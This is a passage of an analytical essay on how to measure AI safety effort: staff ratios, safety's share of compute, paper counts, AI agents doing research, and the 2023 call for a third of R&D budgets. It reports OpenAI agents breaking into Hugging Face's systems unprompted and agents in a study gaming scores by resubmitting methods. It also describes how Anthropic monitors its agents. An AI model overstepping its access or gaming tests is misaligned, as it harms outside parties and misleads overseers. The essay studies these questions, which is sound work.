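If a company did publish the figure, safety's share of the money might well be smaller than its share of the staff, at least where safety research needs little compute. Epoch AI's breakdown includes Z.ai, a Chinese developer that had to publish detailed accounts when it listed its shares. In the first half of 2025, Z.ai spent $183 million on R&D compute and $72 million on staff. At a company with those budgets, a safety team that accounted for 5 percent of staff costs and 1 percent of R&D compute would receive 2.1 percent of the two budgets combined.

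### China without independent funders

Grants can be a poor measure of safety work where philanthropy funds little of it, as in China. ChinaTalk writes that independent AI safety work there "has basically no money", although one or two of the country's 539 billionaires could pay for a sizeable field. Chinese charities received about $21 billion in 2023, compared with $557 billion in the United States. Companies gave 77 percent of the Chinese total, and most donations went to established causes such as health and education.

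Chinese law is part of the reason. The Charity Law of 2016 places charity work under the leadership of the Communist Party. A second law of the same year requires foreign non-profits to register an office or work through an approved Chinese partner, and the security authorities oversee the system. Shawn Shieh, a researcher quoted by ChinaTalk, found that many Chinese non-profits once raised 80 to 90 percent of their money abroad and later raised the same proportion at home. Western donors therefore can't simply make up the shortfall.

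Yet researchers in China publish a lot of safety work. ETO counts 646 safety articles from Carnegie Mellon University for 2019 to 2024, the most of any organisation, followed by 588 from Tsinghua University and 494 from the Chinese Academy of Sciences. ETO defines safety broadly, which raises all three numbers. According to ChinaTalk, Shanghai AI Lab is the state institution that comes closest to focusing on safety. The lab accounts for about a tenth of the papers in a database of Chinese research on the safety of advanced AI, but it also builds its own capable models.

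A comparison of grants would wrongly put China's safety effort close to zero, but it does show how much freedom researchers have to choose their own questions. ChinaTalk argues that a young American can join a small non-profit and spend years on an idea that neither the government nor a leading company considers important, while a Chinese graduate with the same interest usually has to find another job. Headcount is also hard to establish. China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes began in February 2025 as a network of people who already worked at universities and state bodies, so adding its members to those institutions' staff would count them twice.

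### Compute

In September 2026 Anthropic published figures for its own compute. About 6 percent of the compute it used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety work, according to Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. For research carried out by AI itself, the share was 12 percent. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that outsiders track how a company allocates compute, how much AI research AI systems do, and how well the company oversees its agents.

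The two percentages have different bases, so adding them or treating them as the ends of a range makes no sense. Ghaffary wrote in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that 6 to 12 percent of computing resources went to "safety monitoring", depending on the type of research. But Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) lists alignment, interpretability and evaluations as examples of what Anthropic counted, and these are mostly research rather than monitoring.

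If the AI-led research is part of the larger total, safety must have had less than 6 percent of the rest. For example, if AI-led work used a quarter of the research compute, safety's share of the remainder would be 4 percent. Large training runs could explain the difference, since they use many chips and are mainly meant to produce a more capable model. At Anthropic that week, safety received a larger share of the agents' compute than of the rest, which bears on the worry that companies might direct agents mostly at capabilities and leave safety to people.

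Anthropic calls its figures conservative because it counted as capabilities compute any compute that served safety and capabilities equally. The effect depends on how much of this dual-use work the company does. If it took 10 percent of research compute, on top of the 6 percent counted as safety, splitting it evenly would raise safety's share to 11 percent, and counting all of it as safety would raise the share to 16 percent. Anthropic's choice at least prevents it from inflating the figure by relabelling ordinary product work as safety.

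A stricter rule would lower the figure. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies count compute as capabilities compute if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even if it also helps safety. Under Anthropic's rule as Soni describes it, a project that mainly served safety but also made the model slightly more useful could still count as safety, whereas Dean and Larsen would count the whole project as capabilities.

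The sample also covers only 13 to 20 July, according to Infobae, and a company's use of compute can change a lot from one week to the next. If Anthropic had started a training run that doubled its capabilities compute, safety's share would have fallen from 6 to about 3 percent, although the safety researchers would have had as many chips as before. Anthropic expects its numbers to shift if companies agree on pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance. Halving its capabilities research would raise safety's share to 11 percent with no increase in safety research.

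A low share of compute doesn't by itself show that safety research is a low priority. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports Anthropic's caution that some safety research relies more on human expertise than on computing power. For example, working out how a model might deceive its overseers may take weeks of thought and a few small experiments, while testing a new training method may take thousands of chips.

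If safety researchers generally need fewer chips, safety should have a smaller share of compute than of researchers. Glass.ai's estimate of 119 safety staff is about 5 to 7 percent of Anthropic's technical staff, close to safety's 6 percent share of compute. This supports Anthropic's complaint that the estimate was too low, but only weakly, because the two figures come from different months and Glass.ai's count includes safety work that isn't research.

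The compute figure also allows a very rough estimate of Anthropic's safety spending. If 6 percent of the $5.93 billion that the company spent on training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026 went to safety, that was about $356 million in six months. ChinaTalk's estimate for all Western safety philanthropy is $250 million to $600 million in a whole year. The calculation applies one week's share to six earlier months, and "internal use" may include work that isn't research, so the true amount could be much higher or lower. Still, one company's safety compute may cost about as much as all Western safety grants, which is a good reason not to treat grants as the whole of safety spending.

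Tom's Hardware estimates that training, research and internal use took about 66 percent of Anthropic's total compute bill. On that estimate, safety's 6 percent of research compute would be about 4 percent of all the company's compute. Both figures would be correct, so a critic or a press officer could cite whichever suited their case.

*Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes Anthropic's view that compute is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process". Chips are easier to count than hours of thought, but someone still has to decide what each computing job was for. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor figures like these and has suggested that other developers publish comparable ones.

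OpenAI's best-known recent figure for safety compute is for monitoring. After its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI began monitoring its riskiest work more closely. *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the monitoring adds about 20 percent to the compute cost of the work it covers. The figure is unrelated to OpenAI's earlier pledge to give 20 percent of its compute to alignment research.

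The monitoring is an operating cost. It may prevent serious harm, but unlike research it isn't meant to find out how to build safer systems. It also grows with the work it protects, so a company that doubled its risky training would double its spending on monitoring. If monitoring adds 20 percent to the compute a project needs, it takes about 17 percent of the project's total, because work that used 100 chips now uses 120. If the system covered only a quarter of the company's compute, monitoring would take less than 5 percent of the company's total.

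Dean and Larsen give an invented example of what a company might disclose, in which capabilities research takes 64 percent of all compute, other research takes 4 percent, and the models that check for misuse take another 4 percent. They list the last two separately. Merging them would double the company's apparent safety research, although nobody had done any more of it.

### How papers outran people

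Safety's share of conference papers grew much faster than the number of people in dedicated safety jobs. The number of safety papers rose more than fifteenfold, from 48 in 2022 to 744 in 2025, while McAleese's count of technical safety researchers at most doubled. The conferences grew about two and a half times over those years, which explains some of the extra papers but not safety's rising share.

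Most of the new papers come from people outside the organisations that McAleese counted. The conference team searched the full texts of its safety papers for a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers were linked to at least one of these. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers that the team could retrieve were, or about 16 percent. The search missed an estimated tenth of the links to organisations, but correcting for that would add fewer than 20 papers. That leaves roughly 800 safety papers from 2026 by people with no visible tie to the dedicated field.

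Outsiders are only part of the explanation. Papers with a tie to the dedicated field also increased thirtyfold, from 5 to 150, while its staff grew far less. Some of those papers come from university researchers who received a grant, so the papers count as the field's work but the researchers don't count as its staff. Dedicated groups may also have begun to send conferences the kind of work they used to publish as blog posts, which would raise the paper share even if the amount of research stayed the same.

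A paper also takes much less than a researcher's full working year, especially when several people share the work. If each of those 800 papers had five authors who each spent a tenth of the year on it, that would equal 400 full-time researchers, two thirds of the number on McAleese's whole technical list. The five authors and the tenth of a year are guesses, but hardly any of the people who wrote these papers appear in his count. A professor who switches from image recognition to testing chatbots for dangerous answers can raise the paper share within a year without being hired by a safety organisation. She can also switch to something else the following year, which is less likely for someone whose employer exists to work on safety.

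## Whether a lopsided ratio shows that safety is neglected

However people count, they find fewer safety researchers than capabilities researchers, usually by a wide margin. Field-builders, the people who recruit and train safety researchers, often cite this as evidence that society neglects safety. Their argument also relies on several assumptions, and listing them makes it easier to judge.

1. The ratio counts the people on both sides in a comparable way.
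2. The amount of safety work needed grows with the amount of capabilities work.
3. One more researcher is worth more in a field that has few of them.
4. Adding safety researchers makes AI safer.

Conclusion: more people should work on safety.

The argument also assumes that AI is dangerous. Whether a problem is neglected depends partly on how important it is, which a ratio doesn't measure. Far more people make and sell umbrellas than study umbrella safety, but few people would call umbrella safety neglected, because umbrellas pose little danger.

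### Safety work outside the safety teams

Most of the published ratios don't satisfy the first premise, because they compare a list of safety specialists with everyone who attends a conference or works on AI anywhere. A field-builder can concede this and compare staff within the leading companies instead. But the companies object that safety is part of many people's jobs, as Anthropic did when Olson asked it about Glass.ai's count of 119 safety staff.

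There is a good case for having the engineers who build a model also work on its safety. An engineer who keeps instructions for making nerve agents out of the training data prevents a harm that a separate team would otherwise have to find and suppress later. A safety team that sees a model only after training may also find that nobody wants to change it. A company with a small safety team and careful engineers could well be safer than one with a large safety team that everyone ignores.

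But for scattered safety work to make the two sides equal at the four companies that Glass.ai searched, the roughly 5,800 other technical staff would have to spend about 47 percent of their hours on safety. None of the companies gave Olson a figure for that share. According to Anthropic's own figures, which seem to classify compute by the purpose of the work rather than by team, safety uses about 6 percent of its research compute. Accounting for the companies' objection could change the ratio severalfold, but safety would probably still be much the smaller side.

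### A problem of fixed size

New capabilities create new safety work. For example, a model that could only answer questions can delete a customer's files once it has access to a computer, so somebody has to test for that. Old tests also stop being useful. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) note in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* that safety benchmarks need reworking for particular models, because the tasks get easier as models become more capable.

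Other safety problems might need a fixed amount of work, however many people build AI systems. If someone found a reliable way to detect that a model is lying, every company could use it, so doubling the number of companies wouldn't double the number of discoveries needed. Chen and colleagues have some evidence that safety results carry over from one system to another. They had AI agents search for training methods that made small open models less prone to misbehaviour, and the selected methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. This doesn't establish whether such methods would work on a system hundreds of times as large.

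A thought experiment shows when this objection succeeds. Suppose two worlds both have one safety researcher for every 100 capabilities researchers, but the small world has 10 safety researchers and the large world has 10,000. In both worlds, making advanced AI safe takes 20,000 researcher-years, and twice as many people do twice as much work.

| | Small world | Large world |
|---|---|---|
| Safety researchers | 10 | 10,000 |
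| Capabilities researchers | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Years needed to finish the safety work | 2,000 | 2 |
| Years until dangerous systems exist, if building them takes a million researcher-years | 1,000 | 1 |
| Safety work done after ten years | 0.5% | All of it, with eight years to spare |

If the labour of capabilities researchers determines when dangerous systems arrive, both worlds fail because safety work needs twice the time available. A ratio of 1:50 would let that work finish just in time in either world. The ratio is then the right measure, even though the safety problem has a fixed size.

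The result changes if something else, such as the supply of chips, determines when dangerous systems arrive. If they arrive after ten years in both worlds, the large world finishes its safety work long before then, while the small world has barely begun. The two ratios are still identical, so only the absolute number of safety researchers could reveal the difference.

### Speed instead of headcount

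Recent evidence from Anthropic suggests that headcount is a poor guide to the speed of progress. The non-profit METR examined the company's internal data between 12 August and 29 October 2026, using Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that scores had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

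METR's researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. They estimated that about 80 percent of it came from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If so, everything else, including the new staff Anthropic hired, accounts for about a fifth.

These numbers are uncertain. METR's overall estimate is that progress is about twice as fast, but the range is 1.3 to 3 times. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Readers also can't examine much of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of what METR's researchers had found most informative.

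If the estimate is about right, a safety team that once had two years to prepare for a given step in capabilities now has one. If its size and methods stay the same, it does half as much work per step, even though the headcount ratio hasn't changed. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, wrote in response to METR that the rate of acceleration "determines how quickly the risks from advanced models increase" (reprinted in ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

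People who think only slower development would help agree that speed is what matters, and they doubt that recruitment can keep up. Training a researcher takes years. If developers took twice as long over each step, every safety team could do twice as much work on it without hiring anyone. Researchers may also be unable to study some dangerous behaviour until systems capable of it exist, and then a larger team can't make up for having too little time. Some people who hold this view add that big safety teams reassure the public, which makes it easier for companies to carry on.

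This is a strong objection to relying on recruitment alone, but a slowdown helps safety only if somebody uses the time to work on it. In the small world, with ten safety researchers, the slowdown would have to last almost two thousand years. The two policies also support each other, since a larger field could get more done during the same slowdown.

A slowdown depends on decisions that safety researchers don't control. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for one in September 2026. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI backed the call, according to The Indian Express, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump opposed it.

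Still, researchers can influence such decisions in ways that a headcount doesn't measure. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic that month with a public warning about the dangers of AI. A headcount would record his resignation only as the loss of one researcher, but ABC News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version of itself* (2026) credits it with starting much of the debate.

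### What one more researcher is worth

The third premise is about absolute numbers, so the ratio does little to support it. One recruit expands the safety field by a tenth in the small world and by a ten-thousandth in the large one. Research usually has diminishing returns, because people tend to work on the most promising projects first. So the recruit is probably worth far more in the small world, although the ratio is the same.

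The field-builders' best argument starts from the size of the field. 80,000 Hours wrote in 2022 that only about 300 people were working on AI safety, without comparing them with any other group. Someone choosing a career could reasonably conclude that such a small field still had important projects that nobody had started.

By this standard, technical safety research became less neglected between 2022 and 2025. McAleese's count rose from 300 to 600, so one recruit now expands the field by half the percentage that one did before. But the headcount ratio may have become more lopsided over the same years, if capabilities research grew as fast as one of his readers estimated. In that case, someone who used only the ratio would conclude that safety had become more neglected.

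A small field doesn't guarantee that the next recruit will be valuable. The average value of a field's researchers is their total achievement divided by their number, while the marginal value is what one more researcher would add. Suppose five people at one company share enough chips to run two experiments at a time. They may have done excellent work, but a sixth would mostly wait for a turn. At another company, three people can't audit a model before its release because the audit takes four. They have achieved little so far, but a fourth would make the audit possible.

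Direct evidence about unfilled gaps is therefore more useful than any ratio. Staff at Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, write in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that many critical gaps remain for which they haven't received good applications. They were recruiting at the time, which gave them a reason to stress the gaps, but they also see more proposals than almost anyone else.

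Critics who doubt the risk have a more basic disagreement with field-builders. They can accept that the field is small and that another researcher would achieve a lot by its own standards, yet still think the effort is wasted. Ghaffary reports that President Trump dismissed fears about the technology as "a hoax", but that dismissal alone is no reason to doubt the risk. A more serious argument is that warnings of catastrophe concern systems nobody has built yet. Researchers might therefore study the wrong dangers, while engineers could fix real faults as they appear, as they have with other machines.

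That position became harder to hold in 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems without being asked to. The break-in showed that capable systems can do serious damage outside the company that runs them. It supports work on controlling today's agents more strongly than it supports the largest claims about risk, because it doesn't show that AI could cause human extinction. A critic may also be right that some safety research is relevant to neither today's agents nor extinction risk.

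Other critics accept that AI does harm but want to prioritize different harms, such as wrongly refused benefits, surveillance or lost jobs. In their view, a hundred new researchers on catastrophic risk could worsen a second imbalance, between work on catastrophic risk and work on harms that already affect people, because the two compete for some of the same donors and public attention. A field-builder can answer that extinction would be worse than any of these harms, but that argument depends on probabilities and values, which headcounts don't measure.

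### Where new people and results end up

Even if the next researcher could do valuable work, someone has to fund and supervise it. Coefficient Giving's staff expected to make about $1 billion in AI grants in 2026 with money from Good Ventures, their main funding partner. That is well above ChinaTalk's estimate of annual Western safety philanthropy, perhaps because the definitions differ. Staff time still limited what they could fund. They had closed a call for research proposals to free up time to find people who could fill the gaps, and wrote that they would rather have had enough staff to do both.

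A programme that trains a hundred researchers may therefore add less than one that trains a few good grantmakers or supervisors. Researchers also differ greatly in how much they contribute, so the number of recruits is a weak guide to how much a field will gain.

Some people whom field-builders train will do capabilities work. Suppose a programme trains 100 people in a world with 600 safety researchers and 60,000 capabilities researchers. Sixty of them take safety jobs, 20 take capabilities jobs and 20 leave AI. The headcount ratio improves from 1:100 to 1:91, so the programme is a clear success by that measure.

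Whether the programme makes AI safer depends on what the 20 do. It makes things worse if the harm each of them does is more than three times the good each of the 60 does. That is unlikely if the 20 become ordinary members of a field of 60,000, but much more plausible if they are unusually able and join the few teams that build the most advanced systems, which recruit from the same pool of talent.

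Anthropic is the most prominent example of such movement. Former OpenAI staff who were worried about safety founded it in 2021, and it now builds some of the most capable models. Defenders of that choice say that safety researchers need access to the most advanced models, and that a company concerned about safety can set an example for its rivals. METR's investigation counts in their favour because it depended on access that Anthropic chose to give, but the investigators also found that the company was speeding up.

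Researchers can also move from capabilities to safety. Aschenbrenner saw the many capabilities researchers as future recruits for safety, and the large number of safety papers by people outside the dedicated field suggests that some machine learning researchers take up the subject. Comparing the two headcounts would not reveal movement in either direction if equal numbers moved each way.

The results of safety research can also advance capabilities. Training on human feedback began partly as safety research and made chatbots good enough to sell. METR's report could have had a similar effect on a smaller scale. METR investigated how fast Anthropic was progressing because of the risks, but its evidence included what was driving that speed. McCandlish wrote that publishing those details "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". He accepted that withholding them made METR's work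 harder to check.

This objection is strongest against research that explains how to train or run models more effectively. It hardly applies to a test of whether a model will help someone make a poison. A safety result that also speeds up capabilities can still be worth having if it makes a dangerous failure much less likely and brings powerful systems only a few weeks closer. Judging that trade-off requires looking at the research itself, because one project can be worth doing and another not, even if both employ the same number of safety researchers.

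### When AI does much of the research

Headcounts leave out the research that AI agents do, and Anthropic's figures for August 2026 show how much that had come to matter there. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the scale Anthropic used, which Epoch AI developed. The scale runs from AL0, where AI isn't involved, to AL5, where AI can identify a problem, solve it and apply the solution without a human.

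At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic rated 26 percent of its AI research and development at that level, up from less than 1 percent in February. For more than 90 percent of the work, Claude led or, at AL3, did large parts of the task under close human direction. It didn't reach AL5 in any of the work that Anthropic measured. Anthropic made these ratings itself, using internal records such as Slack messages. The 26 percent figure doesn't mean that Claude had replaced 26 percent of the researchers.

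About 30,000 agents, nearly six for every employee, were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. If 12 percent of them worked on safety, matching safety's share of the compute for AI-led research, that would be 3,600 agents, six times the 600 people on McAleese's worldwide list. An agent isn't equivalent to a researcher, and nobody outside the company knows how many of the agents work on safety. But a count that includes those 600 people and none of the agents leaves out a lot of research.

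The company also uses automated systems to check the agents' work. One screens every action before an agent carries it out, and in August it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. Another reviews activity afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 of the most serious cases a week reach a human, according to Mint. A handful of employees could read 50 cases, so the number of human reviewers is a poor measure of how much monitoring takes place.

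Whether automation helps safety as much as capabilities depends on whether agents can do safety research well. A study by Chen and colleagues from August 2026 tested this on ten alignment failures, including deception, pleasing the user at the expense of the truth, and inventing claims. For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and used it to train a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the result, and the agent kept trying for up to 48 hours.

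The agents had to improve scores on three to five safety benchmarks at once without significantly reducing the model's general ability. They never saw the test questions. For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on another benchmark that the researchers had hidden from the agents. In open-ended conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the models the agents trained did better than the originals in almost every case.

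The team also asked 28 human researchers, who had worked on technical AI safety for an average of two and a half years, to devise methods. Each had up to eight hours, and together they supplied 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

Chen and colleagues warn against treating this as a direct comparison. The human volunteers couldn't test an idea and improve it, while the agents could. The agents' score was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck raised it. The study suggests that agents can try many more methods than people can, but not that they have better ideas. The volunteers also may not have been the field's strongest researchers, and staff at a leading company would have had more time and better resources.

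The agents still cost much less than the human researchers. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the chips it used for training, while the human researchers were paid $150 an hour. Five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, less than the $1,200 for one person's eight hours. At those prices, a safety team's budget for agents and chips may limit its research more than its number of staff does.

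A harder test used Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 raised the early version's score on an automated alignment audit to 65 percent. The version Anthropic released after its full alignment training scored 72 percent. The audit covered only the ten failures in the study, so it wouldn't have caught a problem that nobody had thought to include.

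For the same reason, the study is weak evidence about the hardest safety research. The agents could make progress because each failure already had a numerical score. No such score exists for whether a system much more capable than its supervisors is pursuing hidden goals. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes how agents' research on such questions could look convincing but contain systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. A developer would then release a dangerous system, believing it was safe. This could happen even if no agent was trying to deceive anyone.

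Chen and colleagues found that agents in the study cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method to try for a higher score by chance. None of the methods they reported came from attempts that involved cheating. Chen and colleagues warn that agents that pursue high scores more aggressively might manipulate the tests themselves.

They also worry that if AI agents automate research, alignment will improve more slowly than capabilities. A developer can often tell within minutes whether a model has solved a mathematical problem, but some alignment failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days. If so, agents would add more to capabilities research than to safety research. Adding human safety researchers would then be more valuable than one would infer from the ratio, at least for work that agents can't do reliably.

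Multiplying each headcount by a productivity figure wouldn't correct the ratio. Anthropic employees with access to the company's most capable internal model told METR that the model made them about 12 times as productive on average, but METR estimated that the company as a whole was progressing only about twice as fast as before. METR considered the informal staff polls very weak evidence, and speeding up one person's work doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human review of code has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic.

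The same article describes a future Anthropic considers possible, in which companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. A 100-person company with one safety researcher for every 28 other employees would have three or four safety researchers. Their influence would depend mainly on how many agents and chips they had and whether they could delay a release.

### What the ratio can still show

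Despite these qualifications, a headcount ratio gives a rough idea of scale. In every count so far, safety researchers are a minority, though many newcomers assume that most people building AI work on making it safe. A ratio of either 1:16 or 1:100 is enough to correct that assumption, but using the ratio to choose a career or divide a budget requires much more information.

Repeated counts can also show a trend if the method stays the same. If Glass.ai searched the same four companies every March with the same definitions, a steady fall in safety's share would be a reason for concern, even if every figure was too low. Automation makes such a trend harder to interpret, because a company could hire fewer safety researchers and give those it has many more AI agents. A count of people would therefore need to be read alongside a count of agents or compute.

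The ratio's gaps are also a good reason to ask the companies for better figures. Anthropic writes in *When AI builds itself* that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that this requires direct evidence from inside the companies. It has urged other developers to calculate their figures by a public method so that outsiders can compare them. OpenAI announced regular reports of its own in September 2026, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*, but they cover unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its models, not how it divides its staff or compute.

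## The 2023 call for one third of AI research budgets

On 24 October 2023, a week before the first international AI Safety Summit, the paper *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* called on major technology companies and public funders to spend "at least one-third of their AI R&D budget" on safety and ethical use. It described that amount as "comparable to their funding for AI capabilities". Its 24 authors included the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, a Nobel laureate in economics.

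The call's two requirements, that safety get at least one third of the research budget and that its funding be comparable to that for capabilities, don't quite agree. If the budget covers only safety and capabilities, a one-third share gives safety half as much as capabilities, which is "comparable" only in a loose sense. The wording makes more sense if another third pays for research that is neither, such as turning a finished model into products. A company that spent $9 billion on safety and capabilities alone would meet the one-third minimum with $3 billion for safety, but would need $4.5 billion to match its capabilities spending.

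News reports simplified the demand further. Insurance Journal said it was addressed to "artificial intelligence companies and governments", omitting the word "major", so readers could reasonably have thought it also applied to a start-up with ten employees.

### How the wording changed

The original preprint lists five kinds of research that need breakthroughs:

- overseeing systems that may produce false but convincing answers;
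- robustness;
- interpretability;
- evaluations that find dangerous abilities early;
- failures that so far exist mainly in theory, such as a system that pretends to obey.

In a revised preprint, Bengio and colleagues left the sentence about one third unchanged but added a sixth kind of research, "inclusive AI development". This covers methods to reduce bias and to account for the values of the many populations that AI will affect. The addition made clear that fairness research would count, which the phrase "ethical use" had only implied.

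*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, the retitled final version, appeared in *Science* in May 2024. It still asked major technology companies and public funders for at least one third of their AI R&D budgets, and still called this comparable to capabilities funding. The money was now meant for the research problems in the paper as well as for safety and ethical use in general. The final version also added new problems, including how to assess risk and how to make society more resilient, for example by detecting cyberattacks or biological threats that AI makes possible.

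The share therefore stayed the same while the range of work that could count towards it grew. A government that funded AI tools for spotting an engineered virus could make a better case for counting that spending under the 2024 text than under the 2023 one, although such tools protect people from the misuse of AI without making any AI system safer. None of the versions defines an AI R&D budget or specifies how large a company must be to count as "major".

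### Why one third

"Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress" argues for spending much more on safety, partly because some safety problems are unlikely to disappear as AI systems become more capable. Weak oversight may get worse, because a more capable system is better at exploiting the weaknesses. The paper also argues that companies in a race may neglect expensive testing, and that society has to prepare for the largest risks before they appear, whereas it took decades to acknowledge and confront climate change.

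Bengio and colleagues also expected capabilities to advance quickly, because technology companies had enough cash to make their training runs 100 to 1,000 times larger. In a note to the revised preprint, they compare the $113.8 billion in cash and short-term investments that Alphabet, Google's parent company, held at the end of 2022 with the estimated $50 million cost of training GPT-4. OpenAI's chief executive had put the cost of the whole process at more than $100 million. The same figures are evidence against the objection that large companies couldn't afford to spend more on safety.

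"Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress" gives reasons to spend more on safety, but none of them leads to one third. The paper introduces the number with only the words "given the stakes" and does not derive it. Someone who accepted all of its reasons could equally ask for a fifth or a half. A derivation would have to estimate how much each extra dollar for safety reduces the risk, and nobody had a reliable estimate of that in 2023.

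A round number can be useful in a short policy paper because readers remember "one third" more easily than "much more", and anyone with access to a company's accounts can at least try to check it. But the paper gives no reason why 15 percent would be too little, and a company could reject the target on those grounds.

Many of the authors are professors who could apply for the money they wanted public funders to spend. That is a reason to want a derivation of the one-third figure, but only a weak reason to reject the proposal, because scientists who ask for research money often know the subject best. Some also worked for companies that might have had to pay. Shai Shalev-Shwartz, for example, was chief technology officer of Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems.

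### The estimate of 1 to 3 percent

The *Science* version supports its claim that safety is lagging with an estimate that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications are about safety. The estimate relies on two Georgetown University sources rather than an original count. These are Toner and Acharya's 2022 study, *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, and ETO's research almanac, consulted in February 2024. Ashwin Acharya co-wrote both the study and the call for one third.

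Toner and Acharya looked for groups of related papers on robustness, interpretability and reward learning (getting a system to work out what people want from their behaviour or feedback). In a summary of the study, Acharya (2022) compares about 15,000 safety papers with 1.9 million AI papers. That is about 0.8 percent, which excludes safety work outside these three areas.

The almanac gives ETO's higher estimate of 2 percent. Neither source's headline figure is as high as 3 percent, so the top of the authors' range is probably an allowance for error. That would be sensible, since ETO uses a model to identify safety articles and warns that the model sometimes includes articles that don't belong.

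Safety's share of AI research also differs greatly between countries. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* reported in April 2024 that safety made up 5 percent of AI papers with American authors and 1 percent of those with Chinese authors. Safety research also has more influence than its share of articles would imply. According to ETO, the average safety article had 45 citations, compared with 21 for the average AI article, so safety accounts for about 4 percent of AI research when measured by citations.

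The 2 percent estimate is a share of papers, so it doesn't show that budgets had to rise from 2 percent to 33 percent. Most of the cost of a large training run never appears in a publication count. Toner and Acharya also counted a narrower range of work than the call for one third covered. CSET, the Georgetown centre that published their study, explains that "AI safety" has come to refer mainly to technical research. The call also included ethical use, so under its definition the starting share would be higher and the increase smaller.

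If safety received 2 percent of a budget, raising its share to one third without changing total spending would require safety funding to grow about 17-fold and capabilities funding to fall by nearly a third. If the funder kept capabilities spending the same and added money for safety, safety funding would have to grow about 25-fold.

### Other demands for a third

A second statement called for the same share a week later. It came from the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where scientists from China and Western countries met at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. Bengio, Yao, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang, who convened the meeting, had all co-written the October paper. The participants asked leading AI developers to commit at least one third of their AI R&D spending to safety, and government agencies to fund safety and governance research at universities and non-profits in at least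 the same proportion.

The support of Chinese scientists matters because companies often argue that safety spending would help foreign competitors. But the statement isn't independent evidence that one third is the right share, since the people who organised the meeting had just published the same number.

At a conference in Toronto in June 2023, Hinton imagined 99 very smart people trying to make AI better and one trying to stop it from taking over, and suggested that the balance should be more even. In April 2025 he told CBS News that companies should devote about a third of their computing power to safety research. CBS then asked the companies what share they used for it, and none gave a number.

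A third of a company's compute costs less than a third of its research budget, because the budget also covers staff. According to the accounts of the Chinese developer Z.ai, compute made up about 72 percent of its combined spending on R&D compute and staff in the first half of 2025. At a company with that split, a third of the compute would cost about 24 percent of the budget. To bring safety's share up to a third of the budget, the company would also have to assign a third of its staff spending to safety.

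| Demand | Who should act | One third of what | What the money or compute is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues, October 2023 | Major technology companies and public funders | AI R&D budget | Safety and ethical use |
| Bengio and colleagues, May 2024 | The same | AI R&D budget | The same, and the research problems in the paper, including resilience |
| International Dialogues on AI Safety, October 2023 | Leading AI developers; government agencies | AI R&D spending; public funding in the same proportion | Safety for developers; safety and governance research for governments |
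| Hinton, April 2025 | AI companies | Computing power | Safety research |

### What would count

Companies can choose what to include in their AI R&D budgets. Suppose a company spends $6 billion developing new models and $4 billion building products around them. To meet the one-third target, it would have to spend $3.3 billion on safety if it counts both as AI R&D, but $2 billion if it counts only the first. Universities and government agencies face a similar choice. A grant to a hospital that uses machine learning to read X-rays might belong to the AI budget or to the medical one.

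The definition of safety could matter even more. A driver-assistance company like Mobileye could probably claim that a third of its research was already about safety, because its customers need robust systems anyway. A chatbot company could count its work on keeping the product from embarrassing paying customers.

A company with a $3 billion research budget might spend $900 million on making its products reliable and $100 million on controlling systems more capable than people. It would meet the one-third target exactly if the definition of safety research covered both, but its share would be only about 3 percent if the definition covered just the second.

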